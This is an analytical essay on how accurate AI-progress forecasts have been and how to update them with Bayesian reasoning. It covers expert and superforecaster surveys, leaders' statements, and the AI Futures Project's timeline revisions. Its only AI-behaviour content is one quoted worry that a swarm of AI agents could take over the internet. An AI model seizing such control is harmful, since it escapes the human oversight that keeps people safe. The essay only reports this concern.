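In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. The AI Digest's 421 volunteers made their forecasts for 2025 at about the same time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and sends new questions every month. It has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), and it also surveys superforecasters and the public.

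| Survey | Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Will AI reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI Digest, for 2025 | What will OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined annualized revenue be? | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
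| LEAP, 2025 | What will the best FrontierMath score be by 2030? | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP, April to May 2026 | What will the longest 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The tournament had three more AI questions with known answers, on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each question and multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1. That assumes the questions were independent, but better language models raised all four scores at once. If the four results count as one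 surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four ratios.

Experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI because specialists expect a lot from their own field and AI moved fast, rather than because they knew more about AI. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did but were less accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

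Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions other than AI progress. A 2015 study found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence of the same skill on technical subjects or over long periods. AI systems have now matched superforecasters on a broad set of questions. One won a major forecasting contest in September 2026, but that contest also covered many kinds of events.

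The 2022 ranking may be out of date. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's long-run impact by about twice as much as experts had, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Many superforecasters have at least partly corrected their 2022 underestimates of AI progress, so a forecaster who still discounts their views for that error would risk overcorrecting.

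Both groups still forecast too little growth in time horizons. The record was 1.5 hours when that round opened on 20 April, and the forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours. Within three weeks METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (less than the four hours that Naam gives). The forecast implies one doubling every 209 days, close to METR's average of 196 days since 2019. At the rate since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, it would have been 5.8 hours. Extrapolation is still a good starting point, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a program that just extended the current trend. But these forecasters seem to have extrapolated from too long a period.

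The AI Digest's respondents came closer on benchmarks, but they were an unusual group. Epoch AI found that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They were worse at predicting OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, which gives these forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

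### When a good record is luck

The AI Impacts respondents were wrong by about 28 years, but similar earlier surveys had seemed remarkably accurate. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. By his count, AI reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast, two in exactly the year forecast, and six late or not yet. One of the two it reached on time was writing a high-school history essay, in 2023.

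Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. ChatGPT met five of them within about three months, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. AI had reached some of the others before the survey went out.

Alexander suspects that researchers in both surveys gave lengths of time that sounded reasonable, such as five to ten years for a task of medium difficulty. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. If people always say "six years" and the event happens in 2023, a forecast made in 2016 will look much more accurate than one made in 2022, though both used the same method. Wording also changed the answers a great deal, as it did in the 2023 survey. Two versions of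 the 2016 question about human-level AI produced medians of 2061 and 2138.

A forecasting record from one period mostly shows whose habits suited that period. This matters for company leaders, who tend to expect a lot from AI, because the most thorough comparison in their favour covers 18 months in which AI improved very quickly.

### Todd's comparison

In that comparison, from October 2026, Todd ranks leaders above the other groups. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

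Todd also grades his own 2025 forecasts, which were more aggressive than most but still underestimated progress in mathematics and coding. Besides the large miss on FrontierMath, he expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 23% at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% at the end of 2025. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He did better on the 80% time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track.

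He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. The LEAP forecasters seem to have made a similar mistake more than a year later, when they had much less excuse.

Revenue is the exception. Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, while superforecasters expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic keeps growing at its recent pace and OpenAI stays flat, the two will end the year at about $144 billion. Assuming Todd meant the same companies, both forecasts would then be off by a factor of 1.6, with his too high and the superforecasters' too low.

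The most aggressive forecast, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, did surprisingly well. By the figures Todd cites, events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. Even this forecast was too low on revenue. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Testing the rule

Todd's rule allows a wide range of lateness ratios, from 1 to 3. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code falls outside that range if he meant all code, and barely fits if he meant Anthropic's code and we count from his later deadline. Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematicians fits better. Todd dates it to July 2025, so the first major result came within the year Schmidt allowed.

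These predictions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they share a cause. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, a rough formula for the number of independent questions is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between questions were 0.7, for example, five questions would provide as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and 50 would provide only as much as 1.4, so adding more benchmarks from the same 18 months would hardly help. Predictions from a period of slow AI progress would help a great deal, but the recent record has none.

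Some progress was slower than the optimists expected. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. Leaders and other optimists would have ranked much lower on a scorecard made up of questions like that one.

The ranking of the groups also depends on the deadline. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rightly marks this as false, and his Brier score is 0.36. A researcher whose median date was 2054 might have given it 2% and scored a nearly perfect 0.0004. If the deadline had been the end of 2026 and a solution from any AI had counted, McLau's probability would have been at least 60%, so his score would be 0.16 or better, while a researcher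 who gave 4% would score 0.92.

Todd's choice of subjects matters even more. Most of his items are benchmarks, time horizons and revenue, all of which grew quickly. Leaders were less accurate about the economy, including in their warnings about entry-level jobs, while most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect yet. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, also distinguishes AI's improvement from its effects on the world.

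Naam challenges even the capability forecasts, arguing that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could handle, and that the gap between forecast and reality has been growing. This is compatible with Todd's conclusion, because Todd mainly scores what can be measured on a test or in company accounts. But it would be a mistake to apply the 70 to 90% to work that neither tests nor accounts measure.

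Todd's rule is therefore useful for adjusting a leader's prediction about a measurable capability in the next several months, but much less useful for longer periods. For example, Anthropic forecast in March 2025 that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, and allowing up to three times as long would move the date to as late as 2031. Leaders' forecasts about jobs need a separate, larger discount, but there are too few dated forecasts to calculate it.

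### Too slow and too sure

Underestimating progress and being overconfident are different errors. Suppose two people forecast a benchmark score of 40%, one with a 90% interval of 20 to 65 and the other with a 90% interval of 35 to 45, and the result is 60%. Both underestimated the score by 20 points, but only the second was overconfident, because the result fell far outside their interval.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, found a way to detect the second error before anyone knows the answers. Late in 2024 he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked for 90% intervals instead of single figures. One question was what percentage of the other entrants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100", but the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can contain the answer, whatever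 it turns out to be (Carlini, 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*). If the readers had been well calibrated, about 90% of the intervals would contain it.

The pattern held across his questions, and he saw it both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought it would never be useful. His readers chose to take part and may have had little practice with intervals, so the exact figures may not apply to professionals. The eight milestones that fell outside the researchers' intervals in 2022 suggest that professionals have the problem too.

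If people's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, they should be roughly 2.4 times as wide, or wider, because that is the ratio between a 90% and a 50% interval in a bell-shaped distribution. Relying on one expert also understates uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. If "variation" means variance, the spread of the whole panel is about 1.4 times what a typical expert reports.

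In his own forecasts, Todd seems mainly to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. The outcome fell within his interval in three of his five formal forecasts, and in the other two he expected much slower progress than occurred. LEAP generally asks for a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which should contain the answer about half the time. If Todd's intervals cover the same range, three out of five is what we would expect from a well-calibrated forecaster.

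The two errors also need different corrections. Forecasters who predicted progress that was too slow should move their central forecast earlier, while those who were too confident should widen their range in both directions, which also raises the probability they give to progress much slower than expected. After 18 months of surprises in one direction, forecasters may be tempted to move the date earlier and leave the range too narrow.

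A wide range lowers a forecast's score, because most of the outcomes it allows for won't happen. After METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters gave substantial probabilities to drastic change in 2027. Zvi, in *AI #194*, expects critics to call them discredited if 2027 is fairly normal, and argues that they should lose some credibility but not much. The arithmetic supports him. If one forecaster gives drastic change a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%, a normal year favours the sceptic by 0.99/0.70, or 1.4 to 1, while a year of drastic change favours the first forecaster by 30 to 1.

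### A leader's statement as evidence

The weight of a particular statement depends on how much more likely the leader was to make it if it is true than if it is false. Let *m* be the chance that the speaker would say it regardless, for instance to attract investors. Let *q₁* be the chance that a speaker without that motive would say it if it is true, and *q₀* the chance if it is false. Then:

likelihood ratio = [m + (1 − m) × q₁] / [m + (1 − m) × q₀]

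Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will be doing most of a company's research within a year, and the company's chief executive then announces that it will. A speaker who has seen the company's internal data might make this claim 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Someone with no inside knowledge is mostly guessing, so the figures might be 50% and 40%. These numbers are illustrative.

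| Chance of saying it regardless | Ratio, with inside knowledge | New probability | Ratio, without it | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 67% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 29% | 1.07 | 21% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 21% | 1.01 | 20% |

Inside knowledge is worth a great deal when the speaker has no reason to exaggerate, and almost nothing when exaggeration is nearly certain. A reader commenting on Todd's March 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, puts AI leaders in the second group, arguing that it is "their job to overhype" and that we don't take tobacco executives very seriously on the safety of tobacco. This is a good argument for a likelihood ratio near 1, which means giving the leader's statement almost no weight. It is not a reason to treat a leader's optimism as a sign that progress is slow, as some sceptics do.

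Motive does not weaken the evidence from silence, because in this model only a speaker who is not determined to make the announcement ever stays quiet. The ratio for silence is therefore 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, whatever the value of *m*, which lowers the 20% to about 5%. When a leader who usually promotes a date stops mentioning it, that can be better evidence than all the earlier repetitions, unless the silence has another cause, such as a lawyer's advice before a share sale.

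Specific, dated statements deserve more weight because people without good information are less likely to risk making them, which lowers *q₀*. A speaker who predicts a named milestone for a particular month can be embarrassed if it doesn't happen, whereas one who says "AI will change everything" risks nothing if progress stalls.

A forecast also deserves more weight when the company making it has more to lose by being wrong. Anthropic sent its forecast of powerful AI to the US government as a formal recommendation, and as far as Redwood Research knows, no other AI company has an official date. That deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast, although the company still risked little by sending it. Statements to investors are riskier because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. When Anthropic filed to go public, Zvi noticed in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from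 its other rhetoric. When two versions conflict, a forecaster should generally prefer the one that would hurt the company more if it were wrong. A company can lose even more through its spending, such as Anthropic's $900 billion in commitments.

Statements against the speaker's own interest are the hardest to judge. On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. A slowdown would probably cost Anthropic sales, and the company was about two months from going public. If a company with rapidly improving models would make such a call 20% of the time and one with stalled models 5%, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favor of rapid improvement. But warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a slowdown that bound every company would protect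 those in the lead. If those motives raised the figures to 30% and 15%, the ratio would fall to 2.

The agreement of the other two leaders adds little evidence, because they were responding to Amodei's post. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, which is a small piece of separate evidence. Three leaders reaching the same view independently would have been much stronger evidence.

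Amodei also promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which is riskier for him than calling for restraint because they might publish something unwelcome. His most alarming claim is weaker evidence. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet". The claim has a date but no practical test, since nobody will let a swarm try. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, he could say that the capability existed and the safeguards worked.

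Employees' forecasts offer a check on their leaders', because employees see much of the same internal data and have less need to impress investors. But they may own shares, and people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. Zvi reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027, and he thinks the figure should have been over 95%. If "by 2027" includes 2027 itself, 58% is lower than the company's official forecast would suggest, since a system that matched Nobel winners in most disciplines by early 2027 would have a good chance of making at least one such discovery that year.

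## Combining the signals and checking the updates

A forecaster who follows benchmarks, revenue, the speed of research and leaders' statements will often have several pieces of evidence pointing the same way. Bayes' rule lets us multiply their likelihood ratios, but each ratio after the first has to allow for the evidence we have already counted:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the first signal × ratio for the second signal, given the first

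### Signals that share a cause

Suppose the best model passes 90% on two hard mathematics benchmarks in the same year. For illustration, say each result on its own has a 50% chance under the fast hypothesis and a 5% chance under the slow one, a ratio of 10. A model that masters one of these benchmarks will usually master the other, so the second result is weaker evidence once we know the first. It might then have a 90% chance under the fast hypothesis and a 60% chance under the slow one, a ratio of 1.5. Together the results favour the fast hypothesis by 15 to 1, which should move a forecaster who gave it 20% to 79%. Treating the results as independent would give 100 to 1 and move the forecaster too far, to 96%.

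If the model had passed the first benchmark but failed the second, the chances of that failure would have been 10% and 40%, and the combined ratio would have dropped from 10 to 2.5. Related signals are therefore most informative when they disagree. Epoch AI looked for a speedup on four measures and found it on three. Reasoning models drove all three speedups, so together they are not much better evidence than one would have been. The fourth measure, WeirdML, was more useful because it showed no speedup.

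Signals can also share an error. If Naam is right that METR's time horizons, extrapolations from the ECI and *AI 2027* all overstate what AI can do in real work, their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because they are all based on the same kind of clear-cut test. If six test results each favour the fast hypothesis over the gap hypothesis by 1.2 to 1, multiplying them gives about 3 to 1. But if all six tests leave out messy work, the correct combined ratio may be barely above 1.2 to 1. Before counting a new result, it helps to ask how surprising it would be to somebody who already knew the others.

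### Today's forecast as an average of tomorrow's

Bayes' rule also limits how forecasters can expect their own beliefs to change. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the evidence arrives, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(now) = P(signal) × P(after signal) + P(no signal) × P(after no signal)

The profitable AI-run shop, for example, had a 60% chance under the fast hypothesis and a 20% chance under the slow one, so a forecaster who considers the two equally likely should give it a 40% chance. The probability of the fast hypothesis was 75% with the shop and 33% without it, so the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.5, which matches the forecaster's starting probability. If the average were higher than 50%, the forecaster would have a reason to raise the forecast now.

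If a signal's appearance would raise a probability, its absence must lower it. The AI Futures Project applied this reasoning in April 2026 to researchers at AI companies who expected automated coding soon. If nobody at those companies had thought it possible by 2029, that would have been a pretty good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did had to count slightly in its favour.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to fears of catastrophe in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that people became more worried whenever a better model came out, even if they had expected it to be better. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Once it is released, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But while GPT-6 is still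 an abstraction, they might guess that a scary-smart model would mean a risk of only 20%, which gives 18% overall. If the model then turns out as capable as they expected, their estimate jumps from 18% to 50%.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of about 8% if such AI existed, but he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he saw it.

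The same mistake is easy to make with capability forecasts. If someone plans to shorten their timeline when an agent can work for a week unaided, and is fairly sure that one will do so next year, they should shorten it somewhat now.

The rule allows a probability to be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, a sign will mark the river as safe if there is no waterfall. The passengers should be 80% sure that they will see no sign and that the risk will rise to 10%. The average is still 8%, because there is also a 20% chance that the risk will fall to zero. A forecaster whose probabilities rise three updates in a row may therefore have made no error.

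The larger a possible rise in a forecast, the lower the limit on its probability. If a forecaster at probability *p* has a chance *q* of later reaching *x* times *p*, the average of their possible later probabilities is at least *q* × *x* × *p*. That average should equal *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. A sceptic who gives full automation of coding by 2028 a 2% chance should therefore think it at most 10% likely that evidence will ever raise that to 20%. Many sceptics would probably put the likelihood higher, which suggests that their 2% is too low or that they haven't thought about what would change their minds.

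When a forecaster's current probability conflicts with the probabilities they expect to hold later, the rule doesn't determine which to change. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for cases such as a fear of flying, where someone knows being on the plane will distort their judgement. He also warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. A person who was at 0.1% last year and has good reasons to be at 10% now should admit the error.

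### Testing a record of changes

The rule leads to a test of whether somebody updates too much or too little, and the tester doesn't need to know what the right updates were. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare two quantities:

movement = sum of (new probability − old probability)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule with a sound prior, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average, so people should change their minds a lot only if they are learning a lot. In the example with posteriors of 75% and 33%, the average squared change is 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.6 × 0.167², or 0.042. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to an average of 0.208.

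The table applies the test to an invented series, a forecaster's probability that a coding milestone will arrive by the end of 2028.

| Update | Probability | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | – | 0.2475 |
| First | 40% | 0.0225 | 0.2400 |
| Second | 55% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 |
| Third | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.2400 |
| Fourth | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 |

After three updates, the forecaster looks erratic because movement is 0.0475 while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.0075. After the fourth update, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0875. One more piece of news changed the verdict, though the forecaster did nothing to correct the earlier swings.

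A single series is weak evidence because the two quantities are equal only on average, and correct updating can produce a lot of movement by chance. For someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement exceeds about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. Even 1.31 is 15 times the movement in the table. Too little movement is even harder to detect in one series, because a probability can properly rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps if each uneventful week makes the outcome slightly more likely.

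The test becomes useful with many independent questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which takes about a dozen settled questions that start near 50%. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market showed almost no excess movement. We would expect people who overreact to news or forget their prior to move too much, and people who cling to their first opinion to move too little.

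The test has two limits that matter for AI forecasts. It works on probabilities but not on a median date published alone, because we can't judge whether a change in the date is too large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Someone who expects a milestone in 2035, give or take 20 years, can reasonably move by five years on news that should hardly affect a person whose range was 2034 to 2036. The test also doesn't detect late updating. A person who ignores the news for six months and then updates on all of it at once will pass on average, just like a person who looked at the news only twice a year.

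### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often and explains most of the changes, so its record shows how these problems arise in practice. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows later that year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the analysis behind the scenario, described 2027 only as one of the most likely years, though many readers took it for the group's central forecast. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050.

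| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland), 2033 (three outside forecasters) |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (everyone in the group) |

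The milestone changes twice across the rows, so they don't form one series. A superhuman coder has to match a company's best engineer at every coding task and work 30 times as fast, which is somewhat harder than being an Automated Coder. A superhuman AI researcher also has to replace the people who decide what to investigate.

Some of the revisions had nothing to do with news about AI. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland changed the two models behind the forecast in response to criticism, and their medians moved from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. The group later found that a programming error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, shifting one model's median by about nine months. Corrections like these are a good reason to change a forecast, but they aren't evidence that AI has slowed down.

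That is roughly what happened in late 2025, when Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat slower than the scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, concluded that AGI was not coming in 2027. A median of 2030 doesn't support that conclusion, because it leaves half the probability before that date, and Kokotajlo stressed how uncertain he was. Marcus may be right about 2027, but he had rejected the scenario from the beginning, and one optimist's modest revision gave him little reason to become more certain.

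The April 2026 revision moved the forecast about a year and a half the other way. The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons. It had switched to METR's revised set of tasks, added new models including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened its estimate of how long time horizons took to double. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

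A rough calculation shows how much the last two changes matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Three working years are about 6,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings away. At Kokotajlo's old estimate of 5.5 months per doubling, that takes 69 months, and at his new estimate of four months it takes 50. Lowering the target to one working year saves another six months. (The total of 44 months would still end in late 2029. His median was earlier because his model allows the growth itself to speed up.)

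This revision calls for caution for two reasons. The doubling time fell partly because METR had changed its tasks, which isn't evidence of faster progress. Opus 4.6 also appears three times, as one of the new data points, as a sign that the fast trend was continuing, and as Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the target. This reuse is legitimate if he was impressed by something that its time horizon doesn't capture, such as how useful it was in real projects, but otherwise he was counting the same evidence again.

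### Three anchors that agree

By August 2026 the group was unhappy with relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. It added two more ways to anchor the forecast. The first extrapolated coding uplift, which Kokotajlo projected from 2x to about 20x with a doubling time of five months. The second used revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extended that relationship and guessed what the leading company's revenue would be when the milestone arrived.

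Kokotajlo's three anchors gave nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs before anyone calculated the results, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident. It is some evidence that his inputs were consistent with each other, because the calculation would probably have exposed a bad inconsistency.

But the anchors are far from independent. One person chose all the inputs, and someone who expects automation soon may unknowingly choose a low target for each anchor. The group admits that its members may have leaned towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results first. Lifland had seen the output of the simpler uplift model before setting his inputs for it. All three anchors feed into the same larger model, so they share its assumptions about computing power and research staff. They also rely heavily on data from Anthropic, whose staff surveys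 informed the uplift estimate and whose sales drove much of the revenue growth.

The formula for the effective number of independent questions applies to anchors too. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, three anchors count as only 1.25 independent ones. Averaging them would reduce an uncertainty of 18 months to 16, whereas three independent anchors would reduce it to about 10. It would be a better check if three people each set the inputs for a different anchor, without seeing the others' work. The group's disagreements suggest the results would vary. In April, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart on the same evidence.

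Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, trusted the model less. It gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to account for anything the model had left out.

### Reality's pace against the scenario

The group's fourth method is to measure how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027*. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace of its quantitative predictions at about 65% of the scenario's. This figure depended on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, after adding newer data and removing some old predictions, the group estimated 70 to 90%.

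We convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's interval by the pace. An event that the scenario places 21 months after publication would take 23 months at 90% of the scenario's pace, arriving in March 2027, and 30 months at 70%, arriving in October 2027. The group calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75%, about a year earlier than the date implied by Kokotajlo's anchors.

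This method has an advantage because the group wrote down its predictions before the events. But it overlaps with the anchors, since it also grades revenue and test scores. The average also hides large differences. In the February grading, revenue had kept up fairly well, but AI's uplift to research was at only 17% of the predicted pace. This was partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Uplift drives everything in the scenario after early 2027, so a forecaster might reasonably have given that 17% more weight than all the benchmarks together.

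By November, that would have looked like a mistake. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is right, AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. In nine months, research uplift had gone from the group's weakest item to ahead of schedule. Some of that change must be real, but a swing this large also means that at least one of the measurements was poor.

### Who should have been surprised by METR's report

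Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest revision in response to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they take this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had put his median for a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028. After the revision, every member expected one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

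They checked the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Extend self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff estimates |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's published graph |
| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Capability scores and uplift estimates |
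| Keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's 1.7x |

These dates have the same problem as the three anchors, because most of their inputs come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent pace was a one-off burst of catching up, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The last method is the most fragile because it treats 1.7x as a fact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3x. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because the runs that fitted both points were accelerating less steeply.

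Suppose we trusted the August model completely and put a 4% chance on a true speedup of 1.7x or more. METR might report such a figure 50% of the time if the speedup was that large and 10% of the time if it was not. The report would then raise the probability to only 17%, and the most likely explanation would be that METR had overestimated. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong. That is reasonable for a model with so many guessed inputs, but it means they had never fully believed the 4%. A forecaster who suspects that a model may be wrong should widen its range before a surprising result arrives.

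Zvi thought the report should have surprised nobody, and he made only minor changes to his forecast. He argued that anyone who made a major update was probably right to do so but had made a mistake earlier. Some of the evidence had been public for months.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Todd | About 1.2x | Overall pace of AI progress |
| July | Kwa | Over 2x | Researchers' output, from coding agents alone |
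| September | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x | Speedup in progress |
| November | METR | About 2x | Pace of Anthropic's progress, from all causes |

Kwa's figure is an uplift, which implies a smaller acceleration in the overall pace. Even so, someone who had followed these estimates would have expected METR to find a substantial speedup. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3x for the year. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either.

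The evidence looks more one-sided now than it did at the time. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether Anthropic was accelerating and named indicators that would help settle the question. By the autumn, two of them, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon and Anthropic's revenue growth, were weaker than continued acceleration would have implied. A third, whether the next models would also be above the old trend, did point to acceleration, at least on Anthropic's own index. Given these mixed results, a careful forecaster could reasonably have been uncertain in October.

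To separate new information from late updating, we can work out what the forecast should have been the day before METR's report. Suppose somebody gave a large speedup a 10% chance at the start of the year, the public evidence up to October favoured it by 6 to 1, and the report favoured it by a further 3 to 1.

| | Start of year | Day before the report | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates as evidence arrives | 10% | 40% | 67% |
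| Updates only on the report | 10% | 10% | 67% |

Both people end with the right forecast. The second appears to have moved 57 points because of METR's report, but only 27 of those points came from the report, and the other 30 were an overdue response to earlier evidence. If this person had counted only the report's own ratio of 3, the result would have been 25%, which is too low. These numbers are invented, but the AI Futures Project's revision probably also combines a response to new evidence with an overdue response to earlier evidence. Its August forecast came after Kwa's argument and before Anthropic's September estimate, so part of the November jump came from news that had accumulated between scheduled updates.

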